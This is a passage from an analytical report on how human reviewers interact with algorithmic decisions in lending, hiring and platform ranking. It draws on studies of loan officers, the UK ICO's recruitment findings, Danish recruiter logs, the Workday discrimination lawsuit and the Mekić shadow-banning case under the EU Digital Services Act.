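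Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a two-stage experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators added nothing when they had only a large amount of information or only explanations. When they had both, they significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone, and gender gaps also shrank. Lu and Zhang attribute this to active rethinking, in which evaluators connected a newly noticed feature with others they had overlooked.

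That makes sense, because a stated reason can prompt a reviewer to check something only if the file contains something to check. It may help explain why the pluses and minuses in the JRC's laboratory experiment helped recruiters and bankers so little, since they had only a few facts about each applicant. But Lu and Zhang also wrote *The Power of Disagreement* with Wang, and the two studies have similar designs, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent confirmations.

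### Thirty minutes with the applicant

In 2021 a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, automated all its lending decisions. In mid-2023 it brought loan officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 per cent, so the software could no longer offset high risks with higher rates. Competition was also pushing the company to lend to a broader range of small businesses, for which soft information presumably mattered more.

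*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender's current process, in which software collects more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant online for about half an hour, together with the employee who prepared the application. The officer makes the final decision and must record her reasons. Applicants with low scores can still reach a person, whereas in Germany a red light normally prevents this.

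Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The software had recommended rejecting 61 per cent of them, so the officers' review was not a formality. The officers also offered easier terms than the software recommended, with an average interest rate of 14.5 per cent instead of 18.2 per cent, an average credit limit of about 162,000 yuan instead of 127,000, and an average term of 25 months instead of 17.

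The officers' changes also seem to have raised profits modestly. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the company had followed the software. The changes reduced the profit on about 43 per cent of the loans.

The second figure in that comparison is hypothetical. Chen and colleagues had to assume that borrowers would have defaulted as often on the software's terms, that they would have borrowed in proportion to the credit limit, and that the company would have lent the money from rejected loans to other customers at its average rate. The officers' advantage came mainly from lending more. They approved about 27 per cent more credit and earned about 9 per cent more profit. The results were much weaker when Chen and colleagues assumed instead that borrowers would want the same amount whatever their limit.

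They then looked at when officers added or lost money relative to the software. The table converts their estimates into yuan per 100,000 yuan borrowed.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Change in the officer's contribution to profit |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention support from the family | 13% | +460 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +440 |
| Notes are unusually long | 25% | +370 |
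| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +220 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | 14% | +220 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1,000 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals that day | 41% | −700 |
| Application comes from a remote area | 13% | −600 |
| Borrower has loans from other institutions | 38% | −1,470 |
| Officer asks for documents the software has already processed | 18% | −480 |
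| Decision falls close to a public holiday | 5% | −380 |
| Decision falls in a peak hour | 26% | −230 |

The first five rows are evidence that soft information has value. Liu (2026), discussing the paper, points out that researchers usually cannot observe soft information and have relied on substitutes such as the distance between borrower and lender. Chen and colleagues could read what the officers wrote. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a house renovation that was now finished. Software could detect the debts, but perhaps not that the renovation was over. The link may not be wholly causal, since an officer with a strong case for a loan probably has more to write about it.

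Personal ties, targets and tiredness made the officers' changes less profitable. Sharing a home province with the applicant reduced profit by about twice as much as a note about family support raised it, which suggests favouritism more than local knowledge. The company had put up a large screen that showed every officer's approvals in real time, and officers who had fallen behind made less profitable changes. Officers also did worse in the busiest hours of the day, from 10 to 11 a.m. and from 4 to 5 p.m., and around public holidays.

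Chen and colleagues treat two of the rows as signs of algorithm aversion. They reason that software is better at complicated cases, such as borrowers with several loans, and that an officer who asks for a document the software has already processed doesn't trust it. The second measure is questionable because Colorado's law would require a reviewer to consider the primary evidence, so an officer who asks for a bank statement may be doing her job properly. The estimate for that measure also lost statistical significance when Chen and colleagues considered all the circumstances together.

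In July 2024 the company changed how it evaluated officers, giving the default rate of their recent loans the same weight as the number of approvals. The change partly tests the German interviewees' view that incentives shape an analyst's decisions. Afterwards, notes on family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and home-province ties with smaller losses. But the losses associated with falling behind colleagues grew, as did those that Chen and colleagues attribute to fatigue and algorithm aversion. The company also separated its loan approval department from its sales department around the same time, so the new evaluations may not explain all of these changes.

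Interviews on this scale are feasible because the lender earns a lot on each loan. The average officer approved 792 loans in the year. At half an hour each, those interviews took about 400 hours, not counting interviews with applicants she rejected. A lender that earns 13,000 yuan on a loan can pay for that time, but one that earns a few pounds on a small credit card account probably can't.

### When review leaves the applicant worse off

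The Chinese officers usually made loans cheaper than the software proposed, but human review at LendingClub, a US online lender, had the opposite effect. The company selects some borrowers at random for verification, during which a person can reconsider the algorithm's decision. *Second Opinions* (2026) finds that borrowers who went through this verification paid significantly higher interest rates than borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles who did not.

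The reviewers' rate increases helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm had predicted. The paper attributes this to better detection of hidden risk, not to the burden of the higher rates. By most definitions, the review was substantive, because the reviewers could change the result and apparently noticed things the algorithm had missed.

But better detection alone does not explain why rates rose on average. If LendingClub chose borrowers at random, those it verified should have been no riskier as a group than the others. A reviewer who only sorted them more accurately would have raised some rates and lowered others. An average increase means that either the algorithm had been charging everyone too little or the reviewers leaned towards caution. The paper allows for the second explanation, and suggests that reviewers may have been protecting themselves or unsure about the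 AI's recommendation. A borrower who was a good risk could therefore pay more because the company happened to pick her for review.

LendingClub may be doing less of this kind of review. Its chief technology officer told FinAi News that AI was doing a growing share of the company's verifications, and that checking an income or address by hand used to take more than 24 hours.

Review can also harm one group more than another. A bank in Peru tested a psychometric credit score for small businesses. It automatically offered a loan to applicants above a cut-off and sent those below it to a loan officer. In *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?*, Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz Ortega compared applicants just above and just below the cut-off, who should be much alike. Women below it were less likely than men to take out a loan and received smaller amounts, but these differences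 disappeared above it.

The officers' discretion is the more likely explanation for the gap. Applicants' own choices also affect who takes out a loan, but if women had simply wanted less credit, the gap should have appeared on both sides of the cut-off. Human review gave applicants below the cut-off a second chance, and men benefited from it more than women. Full automation would not necessarily have helped these women, though. If the bank had rejected everyone below the cut-off, it would have treated men and women there equally, but none of them would have received a loan.

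Soft information raises a similar problem in China. A loan officer who gives weight to a son's willingness to help with repayments, or to a referral from an existing client, favours applicants with relatives and connections. These ties may well predict repayment, but applicants who have neither are at a disadvantage they can do little about.

Even a successful override may not be good for the borrower. When borrowers do not pay, the Zhejiang company may contact their relatives, acquaintances and business associates to shame them. China does not let individuals declare bankruptcy. Chen and colleagues say the company generally recovers at least the principal, so a loan can be profitable for the company even if the borrower would have been better off without it.

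### What profit and default rates leave out

| Study | What people did | Main outcomes | Whose outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Decided instead of the machine | Profit, default, interest rate | Borrowers whose loans the company won |
| Costello and colleagues | Adjusted recommended credit limits | Payment behaviour, credit scores, orders | Suppliers' business customers |
| Wang and colleagues | Assessed loans with or without the algorithm's reasons | Quality of decisions, including both types of error | Loan applicants |
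| Lu and Zhang | Assessed loans with varying information and explanations | Default, accuracy, gender gaps | Microloan applicants |
| Chen and colleagues | Interviewed applicants and made the final decision | Profit compared with a hypothetical | Approved borrowers |
| *Second Opinions* | Verified randomly selected borrowers | Interest rate, default | Borrowers with identical recorded profiles |
| Arraiz and colleagues | Decided on applicants below a cut-off | Loans and loan sizes, by gender | Applicants near the cut-off |

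Most of these studies measure outcomes that matter to lenders, such as profit. Profit is a reasonable test of whether a loan officer earns her salary, but it can rise at the borrower's expense. The car-loan machine's interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher than the human underwriters', which adds roughly $220 to the total repaid on a five-year, $15,000 loan at about 19 per cent. The machine's borrowers also defaulted less often, so fewer risked losing their cars, and it is hard to say which group was better off overall.

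A lender's default rate can fall while wrongful rejections rise. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default, a rate of 5 per cent. A reviewer then rejects 100 of those 600, of whom 10 would have defaulted and 90 would have repaid. The default rate drops to 4 per cent, and the lender's report shows that improvement but not the 90 people who were wrongly rejected.

There is less evidence on fairness, and it is mixed. Reviewers at the microloan company narrowed the gender gap when they had both full files and explanations, but loan officers in Peru seem to have created one. Neither result provides much evidence about race, disability or age, or about the unusual cases, such as the parents on parental leave, that German bankers gave as their main reason for keeping people involved.

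Almost all of this research is also limited by the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. The Chinese company comes closest to solving this problem, because its officers lent to thousands of people whom the software would have turned down, and their repayments show what the software would have missed. Nobody can check whether the officers were right about the people whom they and the software both rejected, because the company says Chinese data protection law does not allow it to keep rejected applicants' files.

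## What inspections, logs and lawsuits show about hiring

The lenders in these studies could see which of their borrowers repaid. Recent evidence on working recruiters doesn't cover how candidates performed once hired, so it can't show whether recruiters chose well. It comes from a UK regulator's talks with employers, the search logs of a Danish recruitment agency and a US lawsuit against a software vendor. These sources do give some evidence of whose applications recruiters read and whom they picked.

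### What employers told the UK regulator

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) draws on evidence from more than 30 employers who spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation. It named no employers or tools, and it studied how organisations hire, not what happened to the candidates. Employers who volunteer to discuss their hiring with a regulator are probably more confident of their compliance than most, so the faults the ICO found may be more common among other employers.

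The employers mainly used automated tools for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or trainee posts, where candidates have little experience to put on a CV. Before a candidate had spoken to anybody, the software scored CVs, written answers, interview transcripts, and performance in psychometric tests and games. In an example from the ICO's *Key findings*, a chapter of the same report, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 places and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment. A recruiter who read 25 applications an hour would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to read them all.

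Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. They required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand which candidates would go forward. The ICO was not persuaded, because employers could not consistently show what kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. It also frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of weaker candidates.

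The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives the example of a manager whose dashboard marks each candidate red, amber or green. She can open everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice she concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions under Article 22A of the UK GDPR. A hiring round can therefore include meaningful human review only for the candidates who score well.

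This manager's software lets her open a red file, whereas in the German banks a red light normally kept the file from the analyst. She also has the training and the authority, so an inspector who read only the company's procedures would probably approve of them. But she leaves the low scorers unread because she has too many files and expects to find better candidates among the green ones.

Her habit makes sense for the employer, since the people it hires will mostly come from the green group. But it focuses her effort on the mistakes that are easiest to catch later. An interviewer may still notice that the software overrated a candidate, but if it underrated one, nobody will have a chance to notice after the manager's glance.

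The ICO writes of "most" and "many" employers without giving counts, but it cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent reported automating rejections entirely. The share whose companies reject candidates without meaningful review could be higher, because a manager who only monitors automated rejections on a dashboard would probably tell a survey that a person makes the decisions.

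### Reading every application or admitting automation

As in its draft guidance, the ICO does not count a tool's designers as involved in the tool's decisions, even if they chose how much weight a score gives to adaptability. They do that work long before a particular candidate applies.

The ICO takes a different view of what recruiters call "kill questions", yes-or-no questions that remove anyone who lacks, for example, the right to work in the UK. It says the software's output isn't a decision, because the software only enforces a fixed rule. That is sensible for a legal requirement that the employer can't waive, but less convincing for skills and experience, which employers also screen for in this way. Suppose a form asks for five years' experience and a candidate has four years and ten months. A recruiter might still want to interview her, but if she answers honestly, the software removes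 her, and under the ICO's reading she gets neither a review nor the safeguards for automated decisions.

The ICO says employers that use scores can either make sure a person is meaningfully involved in every decision about every candidate, or accept that some decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. In its example of the first option, a recruiter reviews all the candidates' scores, profiles and answers, and can consult their CVs, before deciding on each person.

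The second option may well take less time. If 5 per cent of the 9,900 unsuccessful applicants for those 100 places asked for a review, and each review took half an hour, the company would spend about 250 hours on reviews instead of 400 on reading everything. It would also spend those hours on people who had some reason to think the software was wrong.

The ICO found that most privacy notices were too vague to make clear that software might reject candidates, and some only referred to another company's policy. Candidates could see that they were taking an automated test, but not that its score might end their application. Employers who believed they made no automated decisions also had not set up the required safeguards, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection.

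Many employers had not fully assessed whether their results were biased, and only a few reviewed outcomes regularly. Such checks matter because participants in the résumé experiments missed moderate bias that would have been plain in the totals. *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), a summary by the legal news service MLex, reports that the ICO has ordered some employers to fix their practices and that 16 companies have acted on its recommendations.

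### Two years of searches at a Danish recruitment agency

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, logs which candidates its recruiters look at and contact. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) uses these logs to analyse 58,765 recruiting jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Each job is a search for candidates for one vacancy. Kaya works for Jobindex.

For each vacancy, a recruiter looks for about 15 to 25 suitable people in a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Software first shows her a list of 100 recommended candidates. She can work through the list or skip it, and she can also search the whole database by keyword, job title, location and other criteria. The search results hide names, photos, dates of birth and gender. The people in the database have not applied for the vacancy, so those she doesn't pick get neither a message from her nor a formal rejection.

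To compare the treatment of women and men, Kaya and Bogers calculated a parity ratio:

parity ratio = share of women selected ÷ share of men selected

A ratio of 1 means women and men had the same chance of selection. If recruiters contact 20 of every 10,000 men in the database, a ratio of 0.8 means they contact 16 of every 10,000 women. Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio each month for everyone whose CV was online, then averaged the 27 months. They inferred gender from first names where people had not stated it, and found the same trends using only stated genders. Under US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but this is a rule of thumb with no special standing in Denmark.

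| Candidates | Vacancies | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The software's top candidates | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Contacted from the software's list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| Contacted after further searching | 37,070 | 0.876 |
| All those contacted when the recruiter used the list | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| All those contacted when the recruiter skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |

The first row shows what would have happened if, for each vacancy, the software had automatically contacted the same number of candidates as the recruiter did, starting with those it ranked highest.

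Recruiters who worked from the list chose a more balanced group than the software's top candidates. This result is better than that of the Washington experiment, where participants reproduced nearly all of a moderate bias. The balance also improved as recruiters looked more closely. Among candidates on the list, the ratio was 0.650 for those whose summaries they saw, 0.743 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.791 for those they contacted.

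Kaya and Bogers attribute the improvement to more careful consideration, and suggest that some recruiters may have been aiming for variety, though that would have been hard with gender hidden. Alternatively, the software may have marked women down for something in their CVs that recruiters thought irrelevant. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the software learned from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photos.

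### The freedom to search beyond the list

The most balanced group came from the searches recruiters made after looking at the list. These searches also seem to have produced roughly three-quarters of the people contacted, since the combined ratio of 0.854 is much closer to 0.876 than to 0.791.

The software's list of 100 leaves out more than 99.9 per cent of the Jobindex database, but a recruiter can search the database herself and find people the software ranked 5,000th. A manager who can only approve or reject names on a shortlist cannot do this. Searching also lets the recruiter apply her own criteria to the whole database, whereas a reviewer who opens extra files further down a ranked list is still following the software's order.

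It is harder to tell whether seeing the list first improved the recruiters' searches. Kaya and Bogers think it did, though they could not establish how. The ratio of 0.876 for later searches could also have risen without any change in a recruiter's thinking. Once she has contacted the most obvious candidates from a list that favours men, fewer of those men are left to find, so women make up more of what her search adds. This would not by itself raise the ratio for everyone she contacted, so the relevant comparison is between that ratio with the list, 0.854, and without it, 0.813.

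That comparison has a weakness, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed and which industry it was in. If they tended to skip the list for electricians and use it for office staff, the ratio would be lower for vacancies where they skipped it even if the list had no effect.

The study's figures suggest that something like this happened. The software produced a list for every vacancy, including those where the recruiter ignored it. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 where recruiters used the list and 0.699 across all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they ignored it. Since the same software produced all the lists, the two sets of vacancies apparently differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter made a choice. The difference between 0.854 and 0.813 is 0.041. (Kaya and Bogers give it as 0.063, but that is the difference between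 0.876 and 0.813.) The estimate of 0.03 is rough, and the averages are uncertain enough that the true figure could be considerably smaller or larger. Still, much of the apparent benefit of combining software and recruiter could come from which vacancies recruiters used the list for. Jobindex could test this by deciding at random which vacancies come with a list.

The evidence that recruiters improved on the software's list is stronger, because the improvement holds within the same vacancies. In those vacancies, the ratio rose from 0.710 for the top candidates to 0.791 for the candidates recruiters contacted from the list.

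### What the parity ratio cannot settle

A ratio below 1 does not prove that anyone treated women unfairly, because the main figures compare the selected candidates with everyone in the database, whatever their occupation. An agency with many vacancies for carpenters would contact fewer women even if it treated male and female carpenters alike, since most carpenters are men.

Kaya and Bogers therefore also compared people within 87 job categories. Women were over-represented among those contacted in only 13 of them, so the mix of vacancies does not explain the whole gap. The ratio was 0.59 among electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where women have 64 per cent of the CVs, but 1.39 in executive management, where men have three-quarters. The categories are broad, and software assigned the CVs to them, so differences in qualifications may remain.

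Jobindex doesn't find out whom its clients hire, but it knows that about 15 per cent of the people contacted replied positively, about 14 per cent replied negatively and the rest did not answer. People in more gender-balanced groups were no less likely to reply positively, which is some evidence that recruiters did not achieve balance by contacting people uninterested in the job. The results come from one agency in one country and cover gender but not age or ethnicity.

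### The allegations against Workday

In the United States, a lawsuit may eventually show how such software affects job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its platform and was rejected every time. One rejection came at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, which quotes his interview with the Wall Street Journal. He concluded that no human had read his application.

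Four other people over 40 have joined him as plaintiffs. They say they sent hundreds of applications through Workday and received almost nothing but rejections. Each describes at least one automated rejection for a job whose requirements they believe they met.

The timing of a rejection email is limited evidence of how the decision was made. A system can send a rejection overnight that a recruiter entered in the afternoon. A kill question can also reject somebody within seconds without any AI, using a rule the employer wrote. If a rejection arrives in the middle of the night, probably nobody was reading the application at that moment, but the timing doesn't show whether anyone had read it earlier or whose criteria it failed.

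Legal liability can depend on who set the criteria. Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case, has held that if Workday's software only applied the employer's standards, it would be no different from a spreadsheet, and Workday would not be liable as the employer's agent. The ICO similarly distinguishes kill questions from scores.

### What the court has ruled

Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an "employment agency", as the law firm Proskauer explains in its commentary *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss*. She let him amend it. In July 2024 she let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which could make the company liable as their agent. *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment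 Discrimination Liability* (2024), by the law firm Cooley, calls the ruling a landmark.

According to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

Lin's most important ruling for human review was the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California in May 2025. Workday had argued that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out. Lin pointed to the company's own description of its Candidate Skills Match tool, which compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as, for example, "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She accepted for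 the sake of argument that the software could not reject anyone without some participation by the employer. But she noted that Mobley's claim, that the software participates in the decision, is broader than a claim of automatic rejection.

She also described the alleged injury as having to compete on an unequal footing. An applicant who wants the court to stop the practice doesn't have to prove that they would otherwise have got the job. On this theory, the harm can occur when a recruiter receives an unfairly low score for an applicant, even if the recruiter then reviews the file and makes the final choice. A careful reviewer might reduce the damage, but having one would not by itself defeat the claim.

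The order allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who could then join the age discrimination claim. Lin applied a lenient standard, as is normal at this stage, and relied mainly on the plaintiffs' allegations. She postponed deciding whether the evidence supports them.

In June 2026 the judge allowed most of an amended complaint against Workday to proceed. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the surviving claims include some under California law from applicants in other states, and that she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. So far the court has not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or that it rejected anyone before a human had looked at the application.

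### Where the case stands

Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, a number the court confirmed in October 2026. In September the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris attorneys on the firm's podcast, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs argue that Workday applies common screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide once, for everybody, whether its tools disadvantage particular groups.

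Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that recruiters choose whom to reject. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. If so, that is a serious gap in an age discrimination case. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

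Workday also argues from the plaintiffs' own statements, which describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a long run of rejections that AI was responsible, but it is a poor test of whether the AI made things worse. If an applicant had a 5 per cent chance of an interview with the features off and a 3 per cent chance with them on, both groups of employers would reject her almost every time, even though the software had cut her chances by two-fifths. To detect a difference of that size, somebody would have to compare interview rates across many thousands of applications.

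The lawsuit has already revealed facts that Workday's customers would not normally publish, such as how the scores are labelled and how many of these employers had enabled the features. But each side chooses what to put in its filings, and Workday had an obvious reason to mention the 500 employers. An employer can also defeat a discrimination claim without the court ever deciding whether it used AI, as shown by two recent decisions discussed in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026).

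Few such cases reach a court. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* cites experts who suggest that many applicants don't know that employers use AI to screen them. Mobley began to suspect it only because a rejection email arrived at an odd hour. A rejection sent during business hours would have looked like a recruiter's decision, even if no recruiter had opened his application.

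## What disputes and platform data show about ranking

Mobley at least received emails telling him that employers had rejected him. A marketplace seller whose product falls from 3rd to 40th in search results gets no such message, because nobody has refused her anything, so she notices only that her sales are down.

### Why a position is hard to review

Unlike a loan refusal, which stays the same while somebody examines it, a seller's position in a list may last only until the next search. Two customers who type the same words can also see different orders, because platforms take account of location and past behaviour. A reviewer who opens the seller's complaint on Thursday can't see what buyers saw on Monday unless the platform stored those results.

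Suppose the platform did store them, and the reviewer finds that it recorded the seller's delivery time as nine days instead of two. She corrects the figure, and the product climbs from 40th place to 12th. The 28 products that were in places 12 to 39 each drop by one. Their sellers did nothing wrong, and nobody asks for their side. Most will barely notice, but one product may slip from the first page to the second. A bank that reverses a wrongful refusal doesn't normally have to take a loan away from somebody else.

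The correction also leaves the ranking rule unchanged. If the wrong delivery time came from a courier firm that scans its parcels late, every seller who uses that firm has the same error. The seller who complained now ranks above the others, who are slightly worse off than before.

A reviewer can check facts such as delivery times but has more difficulty judging where a product should rank. Ranking has no equivalent to the fact of whether a loan applicant would have repaid, which exists even if the bank never finds out. Whether a product should be 12th or 15th depends on whether the platform wants the list to maximise sales, match the customer's search terms or give new sellers a chance, and a complaints reviewer has no say in that choice.

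All of this assumes that the seller complains, but a seller may not know about a demotion. Sales fall for many reasons, and a platform may prefer not to announce a demotion because a spammer who learns of one can open a new account.

### How much a place is worth

Researchers can measure the effect of position by reordering a list without changing its items. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) gave students Google results in the original order, with the top two swapped, or in reverse, and tracked their eye movements and clicks. The students tended to favour whatever was at the top, even when the researchers had put a less relevant result there. They clicked further down when the order was reversed, so they were still judging the results for themselves.

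*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some visitors hotels in random order. People were more likely to click on a hotel if it was higher on the list, but once they had opened its page, its position made no further difference to whether they booked. Rankings therefore seem to influence choices mainly by affecting what people look at, as when a recruiter reads down a ranked list of résumés until her time runs out.

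Newer work shows that the order of posts can affect more than clicks. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of more than 1,200 American volunteers. Moving hostile political posts up or down for ten days shifted the volunteers' feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but the researchers produced it without X's cooperation, so outsiders can test some effects of a platform's ranking on their own.

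A better position does not guarantee a better outcome, though, because the people who use a list can weaken either a bias in its order or an attempt to correct one. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021) had people play employers choosing workers, using data from the odd-jobs platform TaskRabbit. Some saw lists from an algorithm designed to give under-represented candidates more prominent places. This generally raised the share of women chosen, but less so in jobs such as moving furniture, where the participants persistently preferred men. At Jobindex, where the search results hid gender, recruiters made a male-heavy list more balanced.

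### The five-day restriction on Danny Mekić

One user discovered a hidden demotion, and the courts examined it in unusual detail. On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam with about 20,000 followers on X, posted a link to a news report about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for images of child abuse. X's keyword-matching software flagged the post and restricted his whole account. X stopped suggesting his name, and his posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who did not follow him.

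X did not tell Mekić about the restriction. He heard about it from other users, who couldn't find him. X lifted the restriction on 16 October after a further review found it unjustified. The review was a success in one sense, since it corrected a mistake within five days, but Mekić had no part in it and did not know the result, because X didn't tell him. He learned which post had caused the restriction from a letter that X's lawyer sent in January 2024.

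A paying subscriber whose account X had restricted brought two cases without a lawyer. In the small-claims case, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled that X had broken its contract with him and had owed him a statement of reasons under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. X argued that the restriction applied to an account, not a specific post. The court replied that hiding an account also hides its posts. X also pointed to the number of messages on its service, but the court noted that the DSA places additional duties on large platforms.

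Mekić won back $1.87 of his subscription fee for the days his account was restricted, plus €162.43 in costs. The court would not declare that X had acted unlawfully, because Mekić now knew the reasons for the restriction and had claimed no other harm.

The other case concerned his right to see his personal data. X argued that people had set the detection system's parameters, so the restriction was not an automated decision. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) rejected this argument one day before the small-claims judgment, and the UK and Finnish regulators have rejected similar ones. The court held that human involvement begins only when a person with authority to change the restriction assesses it and considers all the relevant data.

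The court also held that five days of reduced visibility could affect Mekić significantly, partly because he uses the account professionally. It considered what might have happened if X had reported him to the American organisation that collects reports of child abuse material, including that he might have been refused entry to the United States. X denied making a report, and the court found no evidence of one. The court therefore counted potential effects as well as actual ones, a point that Binns and Veale had identified as unsettled.

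X had to hand over records from Guano, its internal log of actions taken on an account, or pay €4,000 a day. It released them with large parts blacked out. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal then read the originals and rejected most of X's trade secrecy claims, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X could withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because bot operators might learn from X's response times. Irion, Leerssen and Metikos had argued in an expert opinion, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, that the log shows the results of moderation but gives no direct insight into its logic.

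The appeal ruling came on 14 April 2026, two and a half years after a restriction that lasted five days. The Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet* that the ruling applied existing access rights and did not reinterpret them. Other users can therefore rely on the same rights, but they would need patience and legal knowledge comparable to Mekić's.

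They will also need evidence. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, points out that Mekić's restriction was fairly easy to prove because anyone could search for his name and see that he was missing. A simple search would not have shown whether X had only moved his posts lower in people's feeds. Leerssen expects users in that position to struggle with the burden of proof and to depend on regulators, auditors and researchers with access to platform data.

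In a larger award, a Belgian court ordered Meta to pay the politician Tom Vandendriessche €27,279.03 over undisclosed restrictions on his visibility. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court found the automated decisions behind them unlawful under the GDPR, and that a mention of "automated processing" in a privacy policy was not enough to inform users.

### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

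Article 17 of the DSA requires services that host users' content to explain restrictions on it, expressly including demotion. The service must tell the user what the restriction is, which facts led to it, whether software detected the content or made the decision, and how to challenge the result. Leerssen notes limited exceptions for misleading commercial content and law enforcement, but no general exemption for platforms that find the duty too costly. He also describes a serious lack of compliance among major platforms.

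Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform normally pays the fees, but the body cannot impose a binding solution. Most small companies are exempt from both articles, but not from Article 17.

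The ban on solely automated complaint decisions requires a human reviewer but does not specify how much time she has or what she sees. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not let users add explanations or evidence. If that is right, Meta's reviewers may have had little more information than the software, and someone in Mekić's position could not have told them that his post linked to a news report about legislation.

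The definition of a restriction leaves a larger gap. Article 17 applies only when a platform acts because content is illegal or breaks its terms, and most ranking changes have neither cause. If a marketplace gives more weight to delivery speed and the seller drops to 40th place, she gets no statement of reasons and has no right to complain under Article 20. The DSA requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, but she can't learn from a general description why her own product fell. Since users can't tell a penalty from an ordinary change, platforms also have some incentive to treat penalties as ordinary changes.

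A lawsuit can sometimes address ranking itself. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram users struggled to find and permanently save the option of a feed that does not rely on profiling. It won in Amsterdam in October 2025. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) reports that Meta appealed, but made the required changes for Dutch users in January 2026. The changes affected far more people than any individual complaint could, but they gave readers a choice between feeds, which does little to help someone whose post ranks too low in both.

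### What reversal rates measure

According to European Commission figures published in early 2026, people in the EU had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024. The platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or about 30 per cent. Independent dispute bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of those they closed.

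These totals combine demotions with removals and other restrictions, so they don't show how often a complaint restores a demoted post. Demotions are probably underrepresented in complaints, because people can't complain about a demotion they haven't noticed.

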